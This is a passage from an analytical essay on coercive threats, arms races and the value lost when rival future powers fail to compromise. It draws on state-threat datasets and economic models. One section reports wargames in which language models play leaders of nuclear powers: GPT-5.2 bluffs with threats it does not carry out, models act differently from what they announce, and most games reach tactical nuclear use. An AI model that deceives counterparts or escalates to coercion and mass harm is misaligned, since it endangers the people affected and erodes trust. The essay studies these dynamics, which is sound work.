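Both datasets probably miss many threats that worked. More than 90% of Sechser's episodes have a public news source from the time, and Morgan and colleagues found their cases by searching newspapers and news digests for keywords. Both datasets could easily miss a threat that was made in private and obeyed at once, or one so well understood that nobody had to state it. Sechser deliberately leaves out implicit demands.

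If these omissions include one success for each of the 87 that Sechser recorded, the share of threats that failed to win full compliance would fall from 59% to 41%. If they include three for each, it would fall to 26%. Because the dataset covers only compellent threats, it also excludes nuclear deterrence since 1945, the most important example of threats that nobody has carried out.

Including deterrent threats would create a different problem, because it is hard to tell whether they worked. Sechser cites two studies that found success rates of 59% and 50% for deterrent threats made on behalf of allies or between great powers. But a target that does nothing may have given in to the threat or may never have planned to act. A compellent threat requires the target to do something it probably wouldn't have done otherwise, so its success is easier to judge.

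Datasets can also err in the other direction by counting wars that no threat preceded. Sechser criticises an older dataset, by Petersen (1986), for treating every war between states as a failed threat. It includes Egypt and Syria's surprise attack on Israel in 1973, although neither country had made a compellent demand first. Counting such wars makes threats look less successful than they are, and would also make executed threats look more common.

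Another selection effect comes from threats that nobody makes. A state that expects a refusal and doesn't want to fight usually won't make a threat, so the threats we observe are more likely to succeed than a random sample of possible threats would be. This doesn't in itself bias estimates of e, since nobody spends resources carrying out a threat that was never made. It becomes a problem when we apply the rate to agents who would choose differently. An agent that could carry out threats using very few resources might make many that a state would consider too likely to fail.

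Selection also makes it hard to tell why threats fail. In Sechser's data, challengers that spent more on their military than the target got full compliance 36% of the time, compared with 60% for the others. Nuclear powers threatening states without nuclear weapons succeeded in only 6 of 33 episodes (18%), compared with 46% in the remaining episodes. Sechser suggests that targets have more reason to protect their reputation when the challenger is powerful. This fits the earlier extension of the model, in which Bob refuses more often because giving in would leave him worse off later. But weak states may also be more likely to threaten only when they expect to succeed, which would produce the gap even if strength had no effect on how targets respond.

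### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Experiments with AI models avoid some of these problems because the researcher sees every threat, including those that work in private. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and newer models have since replaced all three. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

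Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do and then chose their actual action. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and population centres. The player who escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, while the other twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. At nuclear levels, a player's action also had a 5–15% chance of accidentally escalating further than the player had chosen.

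Claude did roughly what it had announced in 72% of turns, GPT-5.2 in 75% and Gemini in 50%. Claude's actions fell clearly short of its announcements in 10% of turns, GPT-5.2's in 15% and Gemini's in 26%. These are the closest figures to a follow-through rate for threats, but many of the announced actions were mild and threatened nobody.

Payne also counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". The opponent de-escalated in the next turn after 27% of them and held firm or escalated after the other 73%. That 73% looks worse than the 59% in Sechser's data, but one turn is little time to give in. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and, according to Payne, consistently failed to back them up, so the result reflects one model's bluffs more than threats in general. The percentages also measure what the target did next, not whether the threatener carried out the threat.

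One game shows how bluffing can lead to executed threats. GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, and in the last of them it threatened a nuclear attack but launched only a conventional assault. In the next turn it announced a series of tactical nuclear strikes and intended to carry them out. Gemini had noticed the earlier gaps between GPT-5.2's words and actions, and predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. An accident then turned the strikes into full-scale nuclear war. A threatener that often bluffs executes fewer of its threats at first, but its targets learn to refuse its demands even when it isn't bluffing.

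Players rarely carried out the gravest threats on purpose. Of the 42 players, two per game, about 18 at some point threatened the opponent's cities or went further. A player's action reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice by accident. But a player that made a threat this grave could gain enough territory to win at once, leaving no threat to carry out. One deliberate attack among 18 players therefore doesn't show how often refused threats would lead to attacks.

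Below that level, restraint was uncommon. At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and no player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the rules seem to explain at least part of it. Players lost territory when they conceded, and territory decided the winner. A threat against cities gained no more territory than a lesser nuclear threat until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. Players also read in the scenarios that backing down would bring disaster, and in one that the side that hesitated would be annihilated.

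Payne argues that the setting didn't steer the three models, since they behaved very differently in it. Those differences show that the rules didn't fix the outcome, but the rules could still have pushed all three models towards escalation. The models did respond to the situation. For example, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. As Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

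*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, found less escalation. It gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios written by experts and asked them to recommend one of five options, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. It varied which country the model was advising and how the question was framed, and asked each version five times. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

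Unlike in Payne's experiment, the models here answered single questions with no opponent to respond, so a model never had to decide what to do after a target refused its threat. But the results suggest that Payne's high rates of nuclear use depend on the game and can't simply be read as a general preference of the models. They also cast doubt on whether the models have stable preferences about these choices, because all five answers to the same question agreed in only 43% of the crisis cases.

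Older experiments are consistent with this instability. Jensen and colleagues describe wargames from 2024 in which most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no reliable pattern. They also describe later work in which rerunning a crisis simulation changed a model's decisions. Models from different developers also differ in how readily they punish others. Payne reports on an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which two players each choose to cooperate with or betray the other. Google's Gemini retaliated against players who betrayed it, while OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even when this badly hurt their results.

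### What carries over to more capable agents

In all this evidence, targets often refuse to comply with threats, even when the threatener is strong. The two main causes of refusal, private information and concern for reputation, could persist. An AI system that bargained with many others over a long period would have at least as much reason as a state to worry about its reputation.

The rate of follow-through is much less likely to carry over. States bluff because nothing makes them keep their word, and today's models make different choices from one run to the next. An agent with stable aims and a way to commit itself to its threats could carry out every one that was refused. The execution rate would then be 59% if targets refused as often as they did in Sechser's data, and 73% if they refused as often as the models in Payne's games.

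But targets would probably refuse less often if they knew that a threat was real. In Sechser's data, threats backed by troop movements or other shows of force won full compliance 50% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the rest. This is what we would expect if credibility makes targets give in, though some of the difference may arise because states mobilise when they already expect to win. But when Claude played itself in Payne's games, each side found the other highly credible, and they were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 also found its own copy highly credible, but those two played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. Each model played itself only once, so the most we can conclude is that credibility doesn't guarantee restraint.

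States can profit from carrying out threats, for example by gaining territory or protecting their industries, but these profits may not carry over either. If they don't, agents without a binding commitment should follow through less often than states do. A binding commitment removes the later choice, so the lack of profit would matter only when the agent is deciding whether to make one.

For threats like those states make, an execution rate between about 10% and 60% seems defensible. The low end assumes that three successful threats go unrecorded for every one recorded, which means targets refuse 26% of threats. It also assumes that threateners carry out 41% of the threats that targets refuse, the lowest figure in the sanctions table. The high end assumes that targets refuse about as often as in Sechser's data and that threateners always follow through.

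For far more capable agents, the range should be wider, perhaps 1% to 75%. The low end is a judgement that assumes agents can inspect each other well enough to avoid nearly every threat that would fail. The high end assumes that threats are binding and that targets stand firm as often as the models did in Payne's games. More data on states would narrow the range for states but would do little to narrow this one, because it depends on whether agents become able to make binding threats before they become able to find out who will refuse them.

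## How much value conflict destroys

An execution rate of 10% could mean a small loss or a ruined future, depending on how much each failure costs. Rivals can waste resources by arming or racing, worthwhile deals can fall through, war can destroy what the parties are fighting over, and threateners can do what they threatened. (Where no source appears, the arithmetic in this section is this reference's own.)

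### Arming

When two adversaries buy weapons, their purchases can cancel out and leave neither safer. Economists study this waste with a contest model, in which rivals spend resources to improve their chances of winning a prize. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* calls the standard version the Tullock game. In its simplest form, each player's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

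Let the prize be worth 1. If one player spends x and the others together spend Y, that player's expected gain is

x/(x + Y) − x

The gain is greatest when Y/(x + Y)² = 1, where one more unit of spending adds exactly one unit of expected winnings. If all n rivals are alike, Y is (n − 1)x, so each spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize and together they spend (n − 1)/n. Two rivals spend 25% each and waste half the prize, while ten spend 9% each and waste 90%. A player who cuts spending alone ends up worse off. With two rivals, cutting from 0.25 to 0.15 would save 0.1 but lose 0.125 in expected winnings, because the player's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 37.5%.

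Millner and Pratt ran the two-player game as a laboratory experiment in 1989. On average, the players spent 56% of the prize, a little more than the 50% the model predicts.

The formula assumes that the rivals are equally strong, care only about their average gain, choose their spending once and simultaneously, and can't agree on limits beforehand. It also assumes that they can afford to spend this much and that the spending does no good to anyone else. Changing these assumptions can change the answer a lot. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) give a version in which one side has an advantage, such as better technology or favourable geography. If that side wins with probability a when both spend the same amount, the total waste is 2a(1 − a). This is 50% for equals, 18% if a is 0.9 and 2% if a is 0.99. Arming is therefore much less wasteful when ownership is easy to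 defend.

Waste also depends on how decisive extra spending is. Suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to its spending raised to the power r. For r up to 2, two equal rivals waste r/2 of the prize, which is 25% if r is 0.5 and all of it if r is 2. For r above 2, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, found equilibria in which the rivals choose their spending at random. They also showed that no equilibrium wastes more than the prize.

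Nobody knows which values of a and r would apply to rival civilisations. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, knew of no empirical estimates of how weapons translate into victories, even for ordinary wars. Most states today spend only a few per cent of their national income on their armed forces, far less than the model's 50%, partly because most of what they own isn't contested. If only a tenth of all resources were contested, two equal rivals would waste 5% of the total. But enforcing property rights also uses resources. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that the costs of conflict, including this enforcement, far exceed the usual estimates of the losses from taxes and trade barriers. They expect these costs to be lower where law, capable states and social norms restrain conflict.

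Rivals may keep arming even after they agree on who gets what. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that parties with no authority above them have to enforce their own contracts, and that weapons improve a party's bargaining position even if it never uses them. Prolonged arming can also make war more attractive to patient rivals. Suppose two equal rivals contest an annual income of 1 and spend half of it on arms every year, so each keeps 0.25. If one war would permanently destroy 20% of the income but free the winner from ever arming again, each rival would have an even chance of getting 0.8 a year afterwards, an average of 0.4. An enforceable agreement to disarm would be better for both, since each would keep 0.5.

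### Racing to settle space

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, describes how a race for unclaimed stars could use up the resources the racers want. In his model, colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch probes to other stars. Whoever reaches a star first gets it. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of unclaimed stars, partly because the leading probes travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that colonists differ in what they value and that expansion goes on long enough for the fastest to dominate the frontier.

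Suppose a colony can launch N probes but has to launch A for one to survive the journey. It will then found N/A new colonies on average. If this number were above 1 at the frontier, some colonists could give up part of that growth to travel faster, and their descendants would pull ahead. The frontier therefore becomes stable only when N/A falls to 1. Even if each colony then launches a million probes, on average only one will found another colony, and the rest will be lost.

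Colonists who fall behind try to catch up rather than settle down and build something lasting, as long as they keep the values their ancestors needed at the frontier. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. In his model, the trunks represent resources that can't support rapid growth, though a slower wave of settlers might use them later.

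Hanson doesn't estimate what fraction of resources is lost, and his model is compatible with a very small loss. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years. A colony that collected all of its star's light for 1,000 years, used it to launch probes and then left would have used only a ten-millionth of the star's lifetime output. To waste most of a star's energy, colonists would have to extract it much faster than the star radiates it.

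Racers also can't burn resources they don't have yet. If two rivals start with one solar system and can send probes directly to most of the galaxies within reach, they can burn at most that solar system in the race. Larger losses require expansion in stages. For example, if each wave of settlement brings in ten times as much as the previous one, and the settlers burn everything they have won to compete for the next wave, the total loss approaches 10% of everything they win. If each wave brings in only twice as much as the previous one, the loss approaches 50%.

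It is unclear how much energy the racers would choose to burn for extra speed. Increasing a probe's speed from 90% to 99% of the speed of light multiplies the energy it needs by nearly five. Going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies it by another three and a half, and increases the speed by less than 1%. But that increase would get the probe to a galaxy a billion light years away about nine million years earlier, which would matter a great deal if the first to arrive kept all of it.

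An early agreement could remove the reason to race. If everyone knew who owned each galaxy, and the owners could enforce their claims, nobody would gain by getting there first. The founders could build the agreed division into their probes before launch. If the probes copied their instructions almost perfectly, few descendants would come to value speed for its own sake. *How to make the future better* suggests delaying widespread extraction and settlement in space to keep options open, which would also leave time to reach such an agreement. But the delay also requires cooperation. The same essay notes that access to the solar system's resources could increase a country's energy supply a billionfold, so a country with a temporary lead might be very reluctant to wait.

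Racing could plausibly waste anywhere from a negligible fraction to about half of all resources. The lower part of this range looks more likely, because a large loss requires many stages of expansion and a way to burn stars quickly.

### Deals that fall through

Bargaining can waste value even if nobody arms or fights. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983) studied a seller with one item and a possible buyer, each of whom privately knows what the item is worth to them. If the two values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the buyer values the item more half the time. Trading whenever this happens would produce a gain of 1/6, averaged over all cases, including those with no trade.

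No voluntary arrangement can achieve this without an outside subsidy, because the buyer has a reason to understate the item's value and the seller has a reason to overstate it. Under the best possible arrangement, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain is 9/64, or about 84% of the maximum. The number of trades falls much further, from 50% of cases to 28%, but the lost trades are the least valuable ones.

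The missing 16% is a share of the gains from trade, so the parties keep whatever they could achieve without a deal. If they could achieve 0.4 of the best possible value separately and all of it with perfect bargaining, they would still reach about 0.91.

The loss depends on how much doubt there is about whether a deal is worthwhile at all. If everyone knows that the seller values the good at less than 0.5 and the buyer values it at more than 0.5, a fixed price of 0.5 suits both, and no deal fails. The trade in which utilitarians leave the Milky Way to everyone else is similar, since both sides clearly gain. Two groups with linear views are more likely to miss worthwhile deals, because the gains are often small and hard to verify. Deals that need the consent of many groups can also fail, since each group can hold out for better terms. Better ways to prove private information could reduce the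 loss in both cases.

### Destruction in war

No one has published an estimate of the share of stars and matter that a war could make unusable. The physics suggests that most weapons would destroy very little of either. Taking apart a planet like Earth requires about as much energy as the Sun emits in a week, but taking apart the Sun would require tens of millions of years of its output. The planets make up a little over 0.1% of the solar system's mass. A war could therefore destroy every planet and settlement around a star and leave nearly all of its resources intact.

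The survivors would mainly lose time. If they took a million years to rebuild, they would miss about 0.01% of the lifetime output of a star like the Sun. The long-run loss is far greater if nobody survives to rebuild, or if leftover weapons kill anyone who tries. An article in Nautilus argues that colonising space could make human annihilation more likely, contrary to the common hope that spreading out would make humanity safer.

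A few hypothetical weapons could ruin matter itself. Besides vacuum decay, JordanStone discusses strange matter, which might turn ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact. He gives a 20% chance that this danger is physically possible and, if it is, an 80% chance that it could end a galactic civilisation. He thinks a very advanced civilisation could probably stop the spread, though perhaps only after heavy losses. Vacuum decay would be harder to contain, because no warning could travel faster than the destruction.

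The expected loss therefore depends mostly on the chance that someone uses a weapon of this kind. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of a war that destroys only planets, which make up 0.1% of all matter, and a 1% chance of a war that destroys everything within reach. The expected loss is then 1.02%, and nearly all of it comes from the second war.

Better weapons could make wars both rarer and worse. Garfinkel and Skaperdas list the destructiveness of war among the reasons adversaries may prefer to settle. But according to *The Costs of Conflict*, the amount a war destroys is fixed in nearly all economic models, regardless of what the parties have spent on arms. This is a poor assumption for a long arms race, in which the parties may keep spending until one finds a weapon that destroys matter.

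### Why executed threats are different

Arming, failed deals and destruction can at worst leave a resource worth nothing. Suppose that a perfect compromise would be worth 1 and that the parties would achieve nothing without it. If arming wastes half of all resources, failed deals lose 16% of what remains and war destroys 1% of the rest, the future is still worth about 0.42. Higher losses would bring it closer to zero but never below. (Wars also cause suffering, which a full account would subtract, but the two sides fight to win and have little reason to produce as much suffering as possible.)

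Executed threats can make the value of the future negative. If they take up 0.5% of resources in this example and bads weigh 100 times as much as goods (k = 100), they subtract 0.5, and the future is worth about −0.09. With equal weights, they would subtract only 0.005.

A higher k doesn't necessarily mean a greater loss, because Alice can make an effective threat with fewer resources. Suppose she demands 10% of all resources from Bob, who has a linear view and would put them to their best use. He would lose 0.1 by giving in, so he will do so only if the threatened harm is greater than that. Alice has to threaten to use more than 10% of all resources if k is 1, but only just over 0.1% if k is 100. In both cases the threatened harm is just over 0.1. If every threat were only just large enough to make giving in worthwhile, k multiplied by e would depend on how much threateners demanded and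 how often they carried out their threats, and hardly at all on k.

A single threat this small couldn't make the future negative for Bob, since it would harm him about as much as paying would, and he can't pay more than he has. But Alice doesn't know exactly how much Bob minds the harm, so she may threaten more than she needs to. This is especially tempting when k is high. If k is 100, increasing her threat from 0.1% to 1% of all resources would raise the harm from 0.1 to 1, enough to cancel a perfect future.

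### What determines the share spent on threats

The resources held by people willing to make threats put an upper limit on e. If they hold 20% of all resources and never devote more than 5% of that to executed threats, e can't exceed 1%. Below this limit, e depends on how much they have to do to be believed, how long they carry out each threat, and how many threats they make.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a tactic in which Alice carries out part of her threat in advance to prove that she is serious. Some of the harm then happens even if Bob gives in. For example, if she carries out 5% of the threat to convince him and he refuses a quarter of the time, the average threat uses 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25, or about 29%, of the resources that full execution would take. The harm she does in advance should be included in e. If Alice can carry out the threat only in the distant future, long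 after the conflict is over, she can't use this tactic, and Baumann thinks she may find it hard to show that she is committed at all.

How long the harm lasts could matter far more. Suppose Alice can use 1% of all resources for harm at any one time. If the resources last 10 billion years and she stops after a million, she uses a millionth of the total. If she never stops, she uses 1%, which is 10,000 times as much. Once Bob has refused, she has no reason to continue unless she still hopes to change his mind or wants her future threats to be believed. But an unbreakable commitment could force her to continue, and she might make one because a threat of endless harm would frighten Bob more.

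A settlement ends the danger only if it also prevents later threats. If Bob pays and nothing protects him afterwards, Alice can return with a larger demand and more resources to back it. If she makes five independent threats, each with a 25% chance of being carried out, there is a 76% chance that she carries out at least one.

Baumann also considers a "threat auction", in which several threateners try to outdo each other with ever larger threats against the same target. The target can't satisfy them all, so some threats may be carried out even if it is willing to give in. He tentatively expects such auctions not to work well, because the more threats a target faces, the more it gains from refusing them all. A target that shares its values with powerful groups may also be safer, since those groups might retaliate together. But this works only if they cooperate. If Alice threatens ten groups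 at once, each may refuse to give in, hoping that the others will.

The table combines these factors. In every row there is a 50% chance that rivals can threaten each other, and Alice carries out a quarter of her threats in full. In the second and third rows she also carries out 5% of each threat in advance.

| Threats made | Share of all resources used if one is carried out in full | Expected share (e) |
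|---|---|---|
| One, lasting a million years | 0.0001% | About 0.00001% |
| One, lasting as long as the resources do | 1% | 0.14% |
| Five, each lasting as long as the resources do | 1% | 0.72% |

These figures are illustrations. Someone who expected threats to use 10% of all resources would get shares ten times as large in the last two rows. But nearly all of the difference between the first row and the second comes from how long the threatener continues. An agreement that limited how long any retaliation or punishment lasted could therefore reduce e enormously, even if it didn't make threats rarer.

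## Whether the loss outweighs the gain from compromise

If executed threats take up 0.72% of resources, the highest share in the last table, some compromises would still be well worth making and others would do more harm than good. The answer depends on how heavily bads weigh and on how much a party gains by compromising, which is what it can expect with a deal minus what it could expect without one. (Arithmetic with no named source is again this reference's own.)

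### How much compromise can add

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence. The winner can then impose its values on everything within reach. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end most of that suffering, even if most wildlife habitats disappear. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so if each has a 50% chance of winning, each has an expected value of 50.

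The two sides could make a deal instead. The welfarists would eliminate about 60% of the suffering wild animals, choosing those the ecologists care least about, such as insects that no large animal depends on. The welfarists would also keep some of every kind for diversity, and add robot animals and simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60% as good as complete victory. Each side would then get 60 with certainty instead of an expected 50.

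The deal works because each side can get what matters most to it and give up the rest. Tomasik illustrates this with a curve on which, if the welfarists get w points, the ecologists can get 100 − w²/100. The welfarists' first 10 points cost the ecologists only 1. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning the race, the Nash bargaining solution gives them about 88 points and the welfarists about 34, compared with the 80 and 20 they would expect from racing. If the ecologists' chance rises to 99%, the two sides get about 99.6 and 6, so the ecologists gain less than one point.

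A leader who is nearly sure to win therefore has little reason to compromise. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* similarly argues that the United States and China should both prefer sharing power to gambling on it while neither knows who would come out ahead. The expected benefit of sharing shrinks, however, as the outcome becomes clearer. The post compares such a deal to insurance, which nobody can buy for a house that lightning has already struck.

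### Easily satisfied views and linear views

Compromise can bring an enormous gain to someone who wants very little. One of Tomasik's examples is an egoist who only wants one immortal copy of herself. If she had a one-in-a-million chance of winning everything, a deal with a 90% chance of holding would raise her chance of getting that copy to 90%, and the other parties would give up very little.

This assumes that the winner would otherwise take everything. If each party kept resources in proportion to its power, the egoist would probably have enough for her copy already, and compromise would add almost nothing. A minority with a linear view gains from an easily satisfied majority in both cases, because it can always use more resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral trade to a rich collector buying Roman coins that bear Julius Caesar's portrait. He might acquire most of them with a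 tiny fraction of the world's wealth, since most owners would rather have his money.

Two factions with linear values may gain nothing from compromise. Tomasik considers one faction that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples, with the first twice as powerful. If they race, the first has a two-thirds chance of getting everything. If they compromise, it gets two-thirds of everything for certain. With linear values, these outcomes are equally good in expectation, so neither side gains. They could gain if they needed different materials, or if someone designed a staple that could hold paperclips.

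Some preferences make compromise worse than a gamble. Suppose a faction thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. Getting half of all matter would give the faction only a quarter of the value it could get from all of it, while a coin toss for all the matter would give it half that value on average. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

States with linear preferences may also be less willing to keep an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines when a state would do better to race for advanced AI than to cooperate. If cooperating is worth 1, the paper puts the value of winning at 2 to 10 for a state that values resources linearly, and near 1 for a state mostly content with what it has. It then assumes that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%, so racing looks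 rational only to a state that gives itself about 3 to 1 odds of winning. By the same reasoning, if losing is worth nothing, a state would need a 56% chance of winning when victory is worth 2, and only an 11% chance when it is worth 10.

The size of the gain therefore depends on how many of the other bargainers have linear preferences. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. If all altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about one person in ten does.

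Suppose N is 100, everyone has equal power, and the altruists all share one view. They start with 1% of the power. If the easily satisfied nine-tenths take almost nothing and the linear groups divide the rest in proportion to their numbers, the altruists end up with 10%. If N is 1,000, they go from 0.1% to 1%. Compromise multiplies their share by ten in both cases, but most of the future still goes to other purposes.

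The guess could easily be too optimistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that linear preferences can be purely selfish, such as wanting to own galaxies as collector's items. Others might want a bigger galactic art installation than a rival's, and two rivals who want that can't both be satisfied. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return, which doesn't suggest that great wealth makes people much more altruistic. If half of all people had linear preferences, altruists with 1% of the power would end up with only 2%.

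### When threats cancel the gain

Let s be the fraction of achievable value that a view would expect without compromise. With compromise it expects V = g(1 − e) − ke, so compromise pays only while this is more than s. Rearranging gives

e < (g − s)/(g + k)

Suppose for now that nobody would carry out threats if there were no compromise. The table shows the highest e at which a view that would otherwise expect 1% still gains from compromise. The first column shows the share of people who would need to have linear preferences to produce each g in the simple division above.

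| People with linear preferences | Value from compromise (g) | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 90% | 47% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 8% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 50% | 2% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The share of resources that would have to go to executed threats to cancel a view's gain from compromise ranges from one part in ten thousand to nearly half. This threshold depends heavily on both the size of the gain and the weight of bads, so someone who is sure of only one of them can't say much about it.

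Compromise can also become worse than no deal while the future is still good. If g is 2% and k is 1, V stays positive until e reaches about 2%, but once e passes 1%, the outcome without a deal would have been better by the view's standards.

Every party has to agree to a compromise, so e must stay below the lowest threshold among them, which may be the strongest party's. In Tomasik's 80–20 case, with k at 1 for both sides, compromise stops being worthwhile for the welfarists when e passes 10%, and for the ecologists when it passes 4%. (Zero on Tomasik's scale means losing the race, not extinction, so k has to be measured in the same units.) A party that would otherwise expect 99% can gain at most 1 percentage point, so at k = 1 it should refuse to compromise if e is above 0.5%. A minority might therefore miss out on a deal that would benefit it enormously because the majority fears threats.

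The gain is also small when the rivals want nearly the same thing. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014) describes two equally matched superpowers, one of which cares slightly more about reducing suffering. The future would contain X suffering if that one won and 1.02X if the other did, so the expected amount is 1.01X. The essay assumes that a compromise would reduce this to 1.009X, a deliberately conservative gain of about one part in a thousand. Someone who cared only about suffering should reject such a compromise if it led to threats that increased total suffering by more than a thousandth.

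### A cautious and a pessimistic scenario

Multiplying the factors from the earlier sections gives an estimate of e:

e = chance that rivals can threaten each other × average number of threats if they can × share of threats carried out × share of all resources each executed threat uses

Both scenarios below use the middle row of the previous table, where compromise raises a view's prospects from 1% to 10%. In the cautious scenario, serious threats are rare and limited. In the pessimistic one, there are several threats, each lasting as long as the resources do.

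| | Cautious | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that rivals can threaten each other | 50% | 90% |
| Average number of threats if they can | 0.2 | 5 |
| Share of threats carried out | 10% | 50% |
| Share of all resources per executed threat | 0.1% | 1% |
| **Executed-threat share (e)** | **0.001%** | **2.25%** |
| V if k = 1 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| V if k = 10 | 0.100 | −0.127 |
| V if k = 100 | 0.099 | −2.152 |

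In the cautious scenario, threats remove only about a hundredth of the value that compromise secures, even if bads weigh 100 times as much as goods. In the pessimistic scenario, compromise is still clearly worthwhile if bads and goods weigh the same, but the future is worse than extinction if bads weigh at least 10 times as much.

Extortion would make the pessimistic scenario worse by reducing g. If giving in to threats took half the view's resources, g would be 5%, and V at equal weights would fall from 0.075 to 0.026. That is still more than the 0.01 expected without a deal.

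The two values of e differ by a factor of 2,250. Only a factor of 9 comes from the chance that rivals persist and the share of threats carried out, for which there is some relevant evidence. The other factor of 250 comes from the number of threats and the resources used for each, for which there is almost no evidence. Better data on how often states carry out threats would therefore narrow the range only slightly. It would help much more to know whether a threatener would ever devote as much as 1% of all resources to a threat that had already failed.

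### Threats that would happen anyway

So far, every executed threat has counted against compromise. But rivals who never reach an agreement can threaten each other too. Let e₀ be the share of resources that executed threats would use without compromise. The view would then expect s(1 − e₀) − ke₀ without a deal, and compromise pays as long as

e − e₀ < (1 − e₀)(g − s)/(g + k)

When e₀ is small, this is almost the same as the earlier threshold, but it applies only to the *additional* threats. If threats would be equally common with or without compromise, they are no reason to avoid it, however much harm they do. If compromise makes threats rarer, it can be worthwhile even when it brings no other gain.

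This can reverse the conclusion about the pessimistic scenario. Suppose e is 2.25% with compromise and 2% without it. With k at 10, the future is worth −0.127 with compromise and −0.190 without, so compromise is the less bad option. With k at 100, the values are −2.15 and −1.99, so the small increase in threats outweighs the gains from compromise.

Whether compromise adds threats depends largely on what would happen without it. If one side would otherwise win outright and have no rivals left on Earth, a deal that preserved several independent powers would cause most of the threats between them. If the rivals would persist anyway, a deal with rules against threats could easily reduce threats.

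The form of the compromise also matters. The commenter who wanted the United States and China to share one AI system proposed a deal with very few opportunities for threats. Will Aldred, replying to that comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, adds that a combined power would present a united front to any aliens it met.

Tomasik considers spreading the factions evenly across galaxies so that they can keep each other in check locally. This avoids relying on enforcement from millions of light years away, but it also lets rivals in the same galaxy threaten each other without long delays. His other option is to allocate separate regions before anyone launches probes, though he doubts that AI systems can keep the same goals for billions of years. Regions that start out at peace could develop different values and eventually come into conflict, so an estimate of e should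 include the threats their successors might make.

Other losses in the world without compromise matter less to the comparison. For example, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk on whether good values can compete with "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake. A commenter guessed that doing nothing about such competition might lose about 20% of the value of the future in expectation, and that more precautions would be needed if defence didn't have a strong enough advantage in space. A loss of that size would reduce s from 1% to 0.8%, which raises the threshold for g = 10% and k = 1 only from 8.2% to 8.4%. Executed threats in the world without compromise would change the comparison far more, because they create bad things as well as destroying good ones.

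### Whether threats are the main obstacle

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that because executed threats endanger most of the moral views they consider, people should try hard to prevent them even if that requires sacrifices. The pessimistic scenario supports this. With k at 10, halving e would add about 0.11 to the value of the future, more than the 0.09 that compromise would add if nobody carried out any threats.

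But attempts at prevention can backfire. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay assumes a 65% chance that efforts to promote cooperation work and a 35% chance that they reduce cooperation by the same amount, so the expected effect is 30% of the hoped-for one. The same discount would reduce the benefit here from 0.11 to about 0.03.

Threats are also not the main obstacle for every view. If half of all people have linear preferences, the altruists in the example get only 2% of achievable value even when nobody makes a threat. Preventing threats would protect them from a future worse than extinction but still leave them far from a mostly great one. It would do far more for people who could get most of what they want through compromise.

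Others expect capable parties to avoid threats without much outside help. Besides refusing and retaliating, such parties might choose not to make threats because, like the early bargainers who might sign a ban, they may not know which side of a threat they will be on. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that an agent that expects others to reason as it does may worry that deciding to extort someone makes others more likely to extort it.

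Both reasons lose force once an agent is confident that nobody can threaten it. The essay suggests that such an agent might still refrain if it followed the policy that looked best before it knew its own position, but this is an unusual way to reason. The essay also suggests that retaliation, for example through the courts, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare today. An agent safe from retaliation would lack this deterrent.

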